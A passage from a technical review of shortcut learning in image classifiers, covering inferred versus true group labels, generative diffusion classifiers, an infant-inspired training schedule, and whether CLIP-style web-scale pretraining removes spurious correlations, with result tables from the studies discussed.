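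Creager and colleagues applied EIIL to text, using a dataset of online comments where the task is to detect toxic ones and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% with ERM to 67.0%, close to the 69.8% of group DRO with true group labels. However, the reference model they selected, based on worst-group validation accuracy, gave every comment the same answer, so its errors were all the comments of one class. The improvement therefore involved no inference about the nuisance, because the result is equivalent, as Creager and colleagues acknowledge, to running group DRO with the class label as the environment.

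NCT avoids the need for validation group labels by computing worst-group accuracy over the groups its own tree infers. During training, this estimate ranked networks much as true worst-group accuracy did on Waterbirds and CelebA (rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.92), but the rankings agreed less on the digits with scarce 8s (0.43).

However, Garg and colleagues chose among 50 to 100 combinations of settings using the balanced Waterbirds validation set. About half of its images are conflicting examples, compared with 5% in training, and building it required knowledge of the backgrounds. Garg and colleagues describe no similar balancing for CelebA, so NCT's 86.1% there is better evidence that a method can work without group labels.

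### True labels against inferred ones

Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study uses small validation sets. Most of their datasets have 800 training and 200 validation images, and a minority group has only eight training images and two validation images. They ran several correction methods twice on the same trained networks, once with the true nuisance labels and once with inferred ones.

Delzer and Bender inferred the nuisance labels from heatmaps rather than errors, using spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). This method computes how much each part of an image, or each internal feature, contributed to a prediction, then groups images with similar patterns. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they drew the clusters by hand, already knowing which nuisance they were looking for. They still failed on four of the nine dataset versions, including both versions of the CelebA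 hair-colour task, where the clusters followed background colour instead of gender. In one set of tissue slides, the clusters followed a black bar that covered part of some images.

The next table gives average group accuracy, the unweighted mean of the accuracies on the four groups, for the five versions where SpRAy produced labels. "Squares" consists of artificial images in which the brightness of a small square is the core feature and the brightness of the background is the nuisance. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class have that class's usual background. In the asymmetric version, this is true of only one class, and the other is split evenly between backgrounds.

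| Dataset (nuisance) | No correction | DFR, true | DFR, inferred | Group DRO, true | Group DRO, inferred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 77.1% | 76.8% |
| Smiling faces (watermark) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 54.0% | 56.3% | 59.6% |
| Tissue slides (hospital's colouring) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 81.0% | 77.0% |
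| Ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 76.1% | 79.2% | 73.5% |

On the two medical datasets, the inferred labels kept at most about a third of the improvement. For group DRO on the follicles, they kept 1.0 of the 6.7 points. The follicle data are the most realistic of the five because Delzer and Bender left the natural confounding unchanged. The comparison also makes inference look more effective than it was, since it leaves out the four versions where inference failed altogether.

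Group DRO did better with inferred labels on the smiling faces, but the labels themselves probably don't explain the improvement, since only 6 of the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy put in the conflicting group belonged there. Model selection is a more likely explanation. With two validation images in a minority group, classifying one more of them correctly raises average group accuracy on the validation set by 12.5 points, about as much as the largest improvement in the table. DFR had a further disadvantage in most rows because it retrained the last layer on just 32 images, which the network had usually fitted already.

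Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) achieved the best results in the study without using group labels. It edits each image until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the true class has also changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions, with 94.5% on the symmetric squares. Because it creates conflicting examples instead of searching for them, it can also work under full confounding, according to earlier experiments by Bender and colleagues.

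But CFKD's teacher is also an auxiliary signal. In the study, a network trained on data without the confounding stood in for a human expert. With four edits per image, a dataset of 1,000 images needs about 4,000 judgements, whereas labelling the nuisance directly would take 1,000. However, the expert does not have to know in advance what the nuisance is.

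## Can another objective or order of training avoid shortcuts unaided?

Most methods discussed so far keep the ordinary classifier and add something to correct it, such as nuisance labels, edited images or a teacher. Two recent proposals change the training itself and don't require anyone to name a nuisance. One trains a network to model whole images instead of predicting labels. The other starts with blurred, faded training images and gradually sharpens them, in imitation of infant vision. The experiments below involve partial confounding, and its degree is unknown for ImageNet and similar collections.

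### Classifying with an image generator

An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of label y given image x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), which is how probable the image is among images with that label. It then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) p(y′), summed over all labels y′.

If all labels are equally common, the best guess is the label that makes the image most probable.

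This idea is much older than deep learning. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, revived it with diffusion models. During training, their network receives a noisy image together with its label and learns to predict the noise. Such a network doesn't give p(x | y) directly, so they use its prediction error as a substitute. To classify a photograph of a bird:

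1. Draw random noise ε and mix it with the image x to get x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, where ᾱ_t sets how much of the image survives.
2. Have the network predict the noise with "waterbird" as the label, and compute the squared error ‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε‖².
3. Do the same with "landbird", using the same noisy image.
4. Repeat with 100 draws of noise and choose the label with the lower average error.

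The procedure relies on noise being easier to predict when the label fits the image. It takes 200 passes through the network to classify one bird, while an ordinary classifier takes one. The number of passes grows in proportion to the number of classes, as *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) points out, so the same procedure would take 100,000 passes for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Li and colleagues themselves call the amount of computation impractically high.

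### Why the core feature stays in play

An ordinary network can reach a low loss on most Waterbirds images by using the background alone, and then has little left to learn from them. A generative model has to keep learning from those images because it must also account for the bird's pixels.

A model can learn both features and still give one more weight. If bird and background are independent given the label, the logarithm of p(x | waterbird)/p(x | landbird) is the sum of a bird term and a background term. With 95% confounding, a perfect model's background term is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, however much of the picture the background fills. The bird term has no upper limit, because no species of landbird has the label "waterbird". A perfect generative classifier would therefore classify by the bird.

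Li and colleagues tested part of this explanation on CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments. For an ordinary classifier, the gradient from majority-group comments quickly vanished. For a generative text model, it stayed about as large as the gradient from minority-group comments and even grew slightly. This fits the idea that generative training avoids gradient starvation. But a generative model's gradient never has to vanish, since the model can always make a particular example more probable. A persistent gradient therefore shows only that the network keeps learning something, which may not be the core feature.

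They also tested whether generative training helps only by teaching better features. Adding a generative objective to an ordinary text classifier left worst-group accuracy at 35%, while classifying with p(x | y) raised it to 61%, so how the model reaches its decision evidently matters too.

One reason for doubt is that an image's probability depends very little on its class. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) gives the example of a model that is 99.999% sure which of ten classes is the right one. This requires the image to be only about a million times as probable under that class as under any other. The base-10 logarithm of a million is 6, while the logarithm of an image's overall probability runs into the thousands. Training could therefore greatly improve how well a model represents leaves and waves without improving its ability to tell birds apart.

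### Results on five benchmarks

Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers from scratch and chose settings by average per-class accuracy on validation data from the training distribution. They didn't use group labels, even for tuning. They searched over three network sizes, four learning rates and four weight-decay values for the ordinary image classifiers, but left the diffusion model at its default settings.

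Each cell in the table gives two percentages. The first is accuracy on the training distribution. The second is worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital for Camelyon, and accuracy in the worst-performing region at a later time for FMoW, a set of satellite images.

| Dataset | ERM | LfF | JTT | Class balancing | Generative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
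| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 86.4 / 28.9 | 88.1 / 32.9 | 90.8 / 31.6 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 / 50.5 | 90.8 / 34.0 | 91.9 / 42.1 | 94.1 / 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 / 78.3 | 90.5 / 66.3 | 88.1 / 65.8 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 / 27.5 | 49.6 / 31.0 | 52.1 / 31.8 | 39.3 / 26.1 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 / 53.3 | 87.9 / 49.4 | 89.2 / 55.6 | 90.1 / 58.1 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

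The generative classifier has the best second number on every dataset. LfF and JTT, which look for conflicting examples among a model's errors, do no better than ERM on Waterbirds when they have neither pretraining nor group labels for tuning. On CelebA, though, class balancing is only half a point behind the generative classifier. It just shows each class equally often and needs only the class labels, so most of the generative classifier's 19-point lead over ERM isn't specific to generative modelling.

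The ERM baseline on Waterbirds is also unusually weak, probably because it had no pretraining. Classifying by background alone would be right 95% of the time on data like the training set, but this network scored only 88.8%. Most work on Waterbirds starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, as *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) does, and ERM then usually scores 60% to 75% in the worst group. In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023), ERM scored 71.3% at the standard 95% confounding and fell to 30.3% only when the confounding was complete.

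The generative model's 79.4% is better than those pretrained ERM results but well below the 91% to 93% that group DRO and last-layer retraining achieve with pretraining and group labels. On CelebA, even imprecise labels do better. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with five other attributes, including lipstick, a pretrained network trained with group DRO still reached 78.9%.

Li and colleagues trained the diffusion model from scratch, but it works on compressed images, and the network that compresses them came from an earlier image generator already trained on other data. When they replaced that network with a simple linear compression fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, although accuracy at Camelyon's new hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. So more than a third of the lead over ERM on Waterbirds depended on the pretrained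 network.

Li and colleagues compared their generative model with a pretrained classifier only on CelebA. ImageNet pretraining helped the classifier, a ResNet-50, but the generative model still had higher worst-group accuracy at similar overall accuracy. This advantage is called effective robustness. They also found it on CivilComments and possibly Camelyon, but not on Waterbirds or FMoW, where the generative models lie on the same trend line as the ordinary ones. The largest gain in the table may therefore come from a model that learns better from small datasets in general, rather than one that is particularly good at ignoring backgrounds.

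The diffusion model is also much larger, with 395 million weights compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50. Size alone probably doesn't explain the results, because larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, and on CivilComments the generative model had fewer weights than the ERM baseline.

### When the generative classifier loses

To find out when generative classifiers do better, Li and colleagues compared two simple linear methods on artificial data. The core feature is the label, +1 or −1, plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The shortcut is B times the label in 90% of examples and −B times the label in the rest. About a thousand other features are pure noise, which a classifier can use to memorise examples.

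The ordinary classifier was logistic regression, and the generative one was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a bell curve to each class. With σ = 0.15, both were about equally accurate overall, but LDA did much better on conflicting examples. LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands.

The formula for LDA shows why. If the features are independent within each class, a feature's weight is the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. With unlimited data:

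- **The core feature** has averages of 1 and −1 and variance σ², so its weight is 2/σ². In a typical example it adds 2/0.15², or about 89, to the score for the right class.
- **The shortcut** has averages of 0.8B and −0.8B and variance 0.36B², so its weight is 1.6B/0.36B², or 4.4/B. It adds or subtracts 4.4, whatever the size of B.

Making the shortcut larger therefore gives it no advantage in LDA, but in the earlier worked example, gradient descent gave the larger feature a head start.

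But when Li and colleagues raised σ to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression both overall and on conflicting examples. The core feature's typical contribution falls to 2/0.6², or 5.6, only a little more than the shortcut's 4.4. With unlimited data, LDA would get only 63% of conflicting examples right, while logistic regression would get 84% and the core feature alone 95%. LDA does worse than logistic regression because it models the shortcut, which takes only two values, as a bell curve, and so gives it about twice the ideal weight.

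Li and colleagues conclude that generative classifiers prefer features that are consistently predictive. They also find that more noise favours LDA, the generative method, because logistic regression then memorises more. With little noise, logistic regression does better both overall and on conflicting examples. At intermediate noise levels, logistic regression can do better overall while LDA does better on conflicting examples. They match each benchmark to one of these cases using the results in the table, so users can't yet use the analysis to choose a method in advance.

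### Later tests of diffusion classifiers

Later work had less favourable results, though it tested related systems and did not repeat Li and colleagues' experiments. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image generator. To classify an image, they gave the generator a text prompt for each class and chose the class whose prompt gave the lowest noise-prediction error. They compared the generator with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that uses the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 2. The table gives accuracy on 20 ImageNet classes with altered backgrounds.

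| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Generated from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

A conflicting texture lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 19 points and OpenCLIP's by 7. Fathi and colleagues attribute the diffusion classifier's drop to its scoring rule, which adds up the error over the whole image, so a large background counts for more than a small object. The error was larger on the background than on the object at every noise level, but that isn't sufficient evidence by itself, since only differences in error between classes affect which class is chosen. The classifier also became more accurate when the background was generated from the class name, which supports their conclusion that it uses the background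 as a cue.

This seems to contradict the calculation for a perfect model, in which the background's area doesn't matter, but real diffusion models make errors, and errors over a large area can outweigh a clear difference in a small one. Fathi and colleagues' model also learned from captioned web images, whose confounding is unknown, so the result doesn't show how a model trained on Waterbirds would behave.

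In *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization*, Kim, Wi and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion classifiers are markedly less accurate on unusual images than on typical ones, because the training loss favours common ones. This is a concern for avoiding shortcuts because examples that conflict with a shortcut are rare by definition.

Evidence about what these models generate is mixed. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) reports that a diffusion model trained on strongly confounded data learns and amplifies the confounding, so most of its images fit the shortcut. Li and colleagues found the opposite trend on CelebA, where blond men became more probable as training went on. Neither result shows how the models classify, because a model can generate poor or skewed images and still assign the right label the higher probability.

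Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization*, used a generative model only for the last layer of a network trained on several domains. They expected this layer to learn spurious correlations as well, so they added a separate component to disrupt the units that carry them.

### Noise and shape bias

Generative classifiers also favour shape on the cue-conflict test. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024) reported a shape bias of 99% for Imagen, a text-to-image model. They suspected that the noise used in diffusion training was partly responsible, because it hides fine texture before it hides shape. To check this, they added the same sort of noise to an ordinary ResNet-50's training and test images, and its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%. Training on images with less fine detail can therefore produce much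 of the effect without a generative objective.

### A visual diet modelled on infancy

Infants also start with little fine detail, and their vision sharpens over years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, turned measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into a schedule for altering training images. The network and its objective stay the same. The schedule, which they call the developmental visual diet, has three components:

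- **Acuity.** They blur each image by an amount that matches human acuity at the simulated age. For an image 100 pixels wide, 20/600 vision corresponds to a blur of 4 pixels and 20/20 vision to 0.13.
- **Contrast sensitivity.** They split the image into waves of different spatial frequencies and delete those whose power is below a threshold. The threshold is highest at birth and falls with age.
- **Colour.** They mix the image with its greyscale version, I = (1 − S) · I_grey + S · I_colour, where S rises from 0 in newborns to 1 in adults.

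Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings on a small dataset and found that more shape bias tended to come with less accuracy. They picked three versions to compare on ecoset (1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories). The version chosen for shape bias reached a shape bias of 0.90, the one chosen for accuracy reached 0.70, and the one in between reached 0.83. A ResNet-50 trained on clear images reached 0.34, or about 0.43 averaged over training. The accuracy version recognised slightly more ordinary photographs than this baseline (65.0% against 63.0%), while the intermediate version scored 4.3 points lower.

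The increase also appeared on ImageNet and in eight other architectures, with no further tuning. Lu and colleagues describe their shape bias as the strongest reported, although Imagen's 99% was reported earlier. The two figures may not be directly comparable, since Lu and colleagues report a median over categories.

Lu and colleagues trained networks on every combination of acuity, colour and contrast to separate their effects. Shape bias was 0.85 with all three, 0.73 with contrast alone, 0.44 with acuity and colour, and 0.41 with acuity alone. Contrast is clearly the most important, which is surprising because earlier work on infant-like training concentrated on blur. Lu and colleagues say at one point that contrast alone matches all three together, but its shape bias was 0.12 lower. They trained only one network per combination, so some of that difference could be chance.

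Another control used the same levels of acuity, contrast and colour in random order. In three runs of each order, networks that followed the natural order had a consistently higher shape bias after the first 20 simulated months. The order therefore has an effect beyond that of ordinary augmentation.

Critics have questioned what the cue-conflict images measure, so results on another test are useful. IllusionBench contains scenes whose elements form a hidden shape, such as a cat made from the buildings of a village. The baseline identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of images and the shape-favouring network in 36.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images identified it in only 14.3%, despite its strong shape bias on the cue-conflict test. The visual diet thus seems to improve the use of overall shape, although the network still missed almost two thirds of the shapes.

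These results seem to come from a single team so far, and they don't include Waterbirds or any other test of worst-group accuracy. The diet may not help there, because blur hides the details of a bird's bill sooner than it hides the difference between a lake and a forest, so early training could make the background relatively easier to use. IllusionBench doesn't test this, because its hidden shapes are the large-scale structure of the picture.

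### Does either method escape the impossibility theorem?

Lin and colleagues' theorem applies to any method that uses only pooled images and labels, including generative classifiers. With unlimited data, a perfect model of p(x | y) gives, by Bayes' rule, the same answers as a perfect ordinary classifier. In Colored MNIST, shape contributes ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.1, to the log ratio, and colour ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.7. A perfect generative classifier would therefore predict from colour whenever the two disagree, and would get 10% of the test images right. On MCOLOR, where colour is the core feature, the same classifier would be right 85% of the time.

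Its advantage on Waterbirds must therefore come from an inductive bias that matters when data are limited. A preference for consistently predictive features suits Waterbirds, where the bird determines the label, but would be wrong for a task with noisy labels and a very reliable nuisance. Under full confounding, both features predict the label equally well, so this preference can't favor either. A perfect model would then assign zero probability to a waterbird on land under either label, so a real model's answer would depend on how it extrapolates.

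The visual diet has a different bias, toward large, high-contrast structure and away from fine texture and colour. Removing colour at the start would probably help a network learn shape on Colored MNIST, but it would hurt the network on MCOLOR. The schedule also seems a poor choice for satellite images, where the texture of a field can be the core feature.

Whether such a bias counts as an auxiliary signal depends on how researchers chose it. Li and colleagues used default settings on every image dataset and tuned without group labels. They would presumably have done the same for a different nuisance, so their classifier is close to a pure inductive bias, with the pretrained compression network as the main exception.

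The visual diet is harder to classify. It resembles a generic inductive bias in that its basic schedule comes from measurements of human eyesight and is the same for every dataset. But those measurements are information from outside the images and labels, and Lu and colleagues adopted them because they already regarded reliance on texture as the problem. They also chose their settings partly by shape bias, using a test that counts shape as the right answer. This selection supplied a signal about which feature to prefer, even though no training image carried a nuisance label. They tuned only once, on a small dataset, and reused the settings elsewhere. The natural order of the images is a purer case of inductive bias, because shuffling them changed the result even though the training data still contained the same kinds of alteration.

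## Does large-scale pretraining remove the need for a signal?

Researchers can change the training data instead of the training method. CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million captioned web images, and a collection that varied probably contains many exceptions to any particular shortcut. Suppose three equally large collections of bird photographs come from a lakeside reserve, a zoo and a city park, and the background matches the kind of bird in 95%, 60% and 40% of them, respectively. In the combined data it matches in 65%, so the confounding is much weaker than in the reserve's photographs alone, without anyone having to identify background as a nuisance factor.

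Theory on shortcut learning suggests that this should help. In Fazla and Hashemi's model, a network at 95% confounding learns a shortcut faster than the core feature even if the shortcut is only slightly stronger, but at 65% the shortcut has to be 3.3 times as strong. Memorising the exceptions also takes larger weights when there are more of them, which favours using the core feature instead.

More data weakens a correlation only if the correlation is weaker in the added images. People photograph gulls beside water all over the world, so a billion web images could have much the same bias as a thousand. Lin and colleagues' impossibility theorem holds even with unlimited data. The evidence below mostly concerns partial confounding of unknown strength.

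### Captions or variety?

CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained so that the representation of each image is similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. To classify an image without further training (zero-shot classification), CLIP compares it with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a gull", and chooses the class whose sentence is most similar.

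Captions could be an auxiliary signal because they often name more than the class. One ImageNet photograph of a drake is titled "Reflected Duck" on Flickr, where it came from, and its tags include "lake", "water" and "bird". The ImageNet label attaches the whole picture to the word "drake", whereas the caption has separate words for the bird and the lake. Nothing in the caption marks either one as the nuisance, but whoever writes the prompts decides that by asking about birds.

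Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, identify two theoretical reasons why training a network to match images with captions could make it more robust to distribution shift. A network that has to match each photo of a gull with its own caption must tell gulls apart, so it can learn features that vary a lot within the class. Details that captions mention for one class can also help the network learn other classes.

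*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested whether captions matter in practice by separating their effect from that of the images. CLIP loses about 6 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set for the same classes, while most networks trained on ImageNet lose 12. Earlier studies had shown that training on more images from the same distribution doesn't raise effective robustness, so the remaining possible causes of CLIP's smaller drop were the captions, the variety of the images, the prompts and the contrastive loss.

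In one experiment, researchers recovered the Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained a ResNet-50 on these images twice, once with that text and once with class labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, both versions did about equally well on most of the shifted test sets, and neither came close to the original CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

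Another experiment used about 15 million captioned Flickr images. One network trained on all the images and captions, as CLIP does. The other trained first on the images alone, then on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, with that class as the label. The CLIP-style network scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on shifted data, while the other scored 35.7% and 18.8%. Both kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted data. Contrastive training on ImageNet alone produced little or no effective robustness, and changing the prompts helped no more than mixing in random guesses.

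Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the images is the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let people assemble varied data without labelling it consistently. This seems right for the tests they used, but their networks were much less accurate than the original CLIP, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause as an open question. Xue and colleagues' theory favours detailed captions, and many Flickr titles lack detail, so the result doesn't refute it. None of the test sets isolates one nuisance, so captions might still help a network separate birds from lakes.

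### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness compares a model with a curve fitted to other models, which makes sense only if those models follow a regular pattern. They often do. *Accuracy on the Line*, a 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues, reports a strong correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic pose task. The usual formal statement is that, for every model f,

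|Φ⁻¹(A_ID(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(A_OOD(f))| ≤ ε,

where A_ID and A_OOD are the two accuracies, a sets the slope and ε the permitted scatter. Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left. For example, if a = 2 and ε = 0, a model with 84% in-distribution accuracy gets 69% OOD, and one with 98% gets 85%.

Many researchers took this pattern as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. A harmful shortcut raises in-distribution accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy, so if models differ in how much they rely on it, the line should slope downwards. This happens in Colored MNIST, where using colour instead of shape raises training accuracy by 10 points and lowers test accuracy by 65.

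Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the pattern instead reveals a fault in the benchmarks. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. According to a related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the nuisance's correlation with the label must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the test data.

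To see why a small change isn't enough, suppose one network classifies by the bird and is right 85% of the time on both training and test images. Another classifies by the background, which matches the bird in 95% of the training images. If the background matches in 90% of the test images, the second network scores higher on both sets, so the benchmark favors the shortcut. If it matches in only 50%, the second network still scores higher in training but scores 35 points lower on the test.

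Most of the leading OOD datasets in Salaudeen and colleagues' audit showed accuracy on the line. *Spawrious* (2023) had already criticized DomainBed and WILDS on similar grounds, noting that the WILDS satellite test uses images from later years and doesn't reverse the correlations in the training data. This may help explain why ordinary training (ERM) was so hard to beat on those benchmarks.

Such a benchmark could miss a shortcut like the one described in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), where a network learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert after the diagnosis. The shortcut would still work at a second hospital that also X-rays patients after treatment, so only a test on untreated patients would reveal it.

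A benchmark with accuracy on the line can still be useful. If the second hospital only wants to know how often the network will be right on its usual mix of patients, average accuracy there is the correct measure, but it isn't evidence that the network bases its predictions on the lungs.

### Reversals inside the average

Even when a test set as a whole shows accuracy on the line, parts of it may not. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such parts with a method called OODSelect:

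1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same in-distribution data, and record which OOD images each one classifies correctly.
2. Give each OOD image a selection weight s_j between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights to minimise corr(A_ID, A_OOD^s) + λ(S − Σ s_j)², where A_OOD^s is accuracy on the selected images, S is how many images to select and λ is the strength of the size penalty.
3. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the selection.

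The table shows the largest subsets found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, meaning models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse on them.

| Dataset | What is new in the OOD data | OOD images | Images in subset | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chest X-rays | hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | source of the photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
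| Camelyon, hospital 4 | hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | wildlife camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | sketches instead of other styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the full set and −0.60 for the subset. On Terra Incognita, it was 0.89 for the full set and −0.77 for a subset of up to 1,000 images. The bobcats in that subset, for example, were partly hidden or filmed in infrared, while the others were in the centre of the picture in daylight.

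A search designed to find negative correlations will tend to find some, so the controls matter. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets. It was near zero on subsets of the most frequently misclassified images, so difficulty or wrong labels alone don't explain the reversal. The reversal also persisted, though with a different strength, when the models used to select the subset had a different kind of architecture from the models used to check it. On the X-rays, healthy images were about as common in the subset (39%) as in the full set (38%), so it is unlikely that the more accurate models just reported disease more often.

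These controls use new models on the same images, so it is less certain that the reversal would reappear in new, similar patients. The reversal also doesn't identify the nuisance factor. The X-ray subset had more patients in the category "Pleural Other" (68% against 61%) and differed in sex and race, but any of these differences could merely accompany the real cause. Still, the evidence shows that a strong positive correlation across a whole test set doesn't rule out harmful shortcuts.

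### Were the test images really new?

Web-scale training creates another problem for out-of-distribution tests, because the training data may already include the kinds of images that are supposed to be new. ImageNet contains few drawings, so sketches are a fair test of whether a network trained on it can recognise objects without their usual texture. They are a less fair test for CLIP, because its training data contains millions of drawings.

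Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters. They hand-labelled 19,000 images from LAION-200M, a web collection of about 200 million captioned images without near-duplicates, and used them to train classifiers to separate natural photographs from renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They set strict thresholds to exclude ambiguous images, which left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each and tested them on standard test sets cleaned in the same way.

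| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on the random sample. The random sample also contained many ambiguous images, but in the mixed sets, clear renditions were enough to restore the lost accuracy. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this pattern to hold at larger scales, which they couldn't test.

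An earlier study removed training images that closely resembled the test sets and found that CLIP still did well. But according to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, such as sketches. A network can learn to recognize sketches from these images even if none of them closely resembles a test image.

They conclude that web-scale training creates an illusion of OOD generalisation. That is fair if the question is whether CLIP can handle a style it has never seen. For a network that needs to ignore texture, though, a sketch of a dog that leaves out the fur is a useful training example, because it separates the dog's shape from its usual texture. The experiment therefore supports the idea that varied data can replace an explicit signal, as long as the data varies in the relevant nuisance factor. More photographs were a poor substitute for renditions,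 although networks that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

The networks trained only on photographs also matched the effective robustness of ordinary CLIP on three sets of natural images. One of these, ObjectNet, shows household objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. CLIP's advantage on these three sets evidently doesn't depend on drawings. It may still depend on photographs with unusual backgrounds or angles, which remained in the training data.

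### Evidence for fewer familiar shortcuts

Texture is the longest-documented shortcut. In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) tested an open CLIP model at 65 stages of training. They checked whether it matched each of Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict images more closely with a sentence naming the shape or one naming the texture. Texture bias was strong early in training and then declined, while accuracy kept rising. The model also became less sensitive to noise.

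This fits the theory that networks learn the most available feature first and can later correct this if the training data keeps supplying exceptions. Web data contains many more exceptions than Waterbirds. But the study covers one model and doesn't vary the data, so it can't show that variety caused the decline. The doubts about what cue-conflict images measure also apply. SigLIP, also trained on images with text, did far better on Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams than a transformer of the same size trained on labels. This is better evidence that the use of shape itself has improved.

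Backgrounds also have a limited effect on some of these models. In Fathi and colleagues' tests, for example, OpenCLIP was almost as accurate without the background as with it.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models on the images that OODSelect had chosen, without training them on the benchmarks. Models that did better on the in-distribution images tended to do better on these too, with correlations of at least 0.62 on every image dataset they list. The simplest explanation is that a model never trained on images from three particular wildlife cameras could not have learned shortcuts specific to those cameras. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against calling this robustness, because the models may have trained on both sets of images or on neither.

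### Evidence for remaining shortcuts

In 2024, Wang and colleagues introduced CounterAnimal to look for background shortcuts in CLIP. *SwordBench* describes the dataset as photographs of 45 kinds of animal, divided between typical habitats and uncommon backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every CLIP model in the original comparison was more than 5 points less accurate on the uncommon backgrounds.

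The two halves contain different photographs of different animals, so these drops are not direct evidence of reliance on backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* applies OCCAM, which isolates the object from its background before classifying it. If the background caused the whole drop, isolating the object should remove the drop. For some models the drop hardly changed, staying at around 10 points for one and 6 for another.

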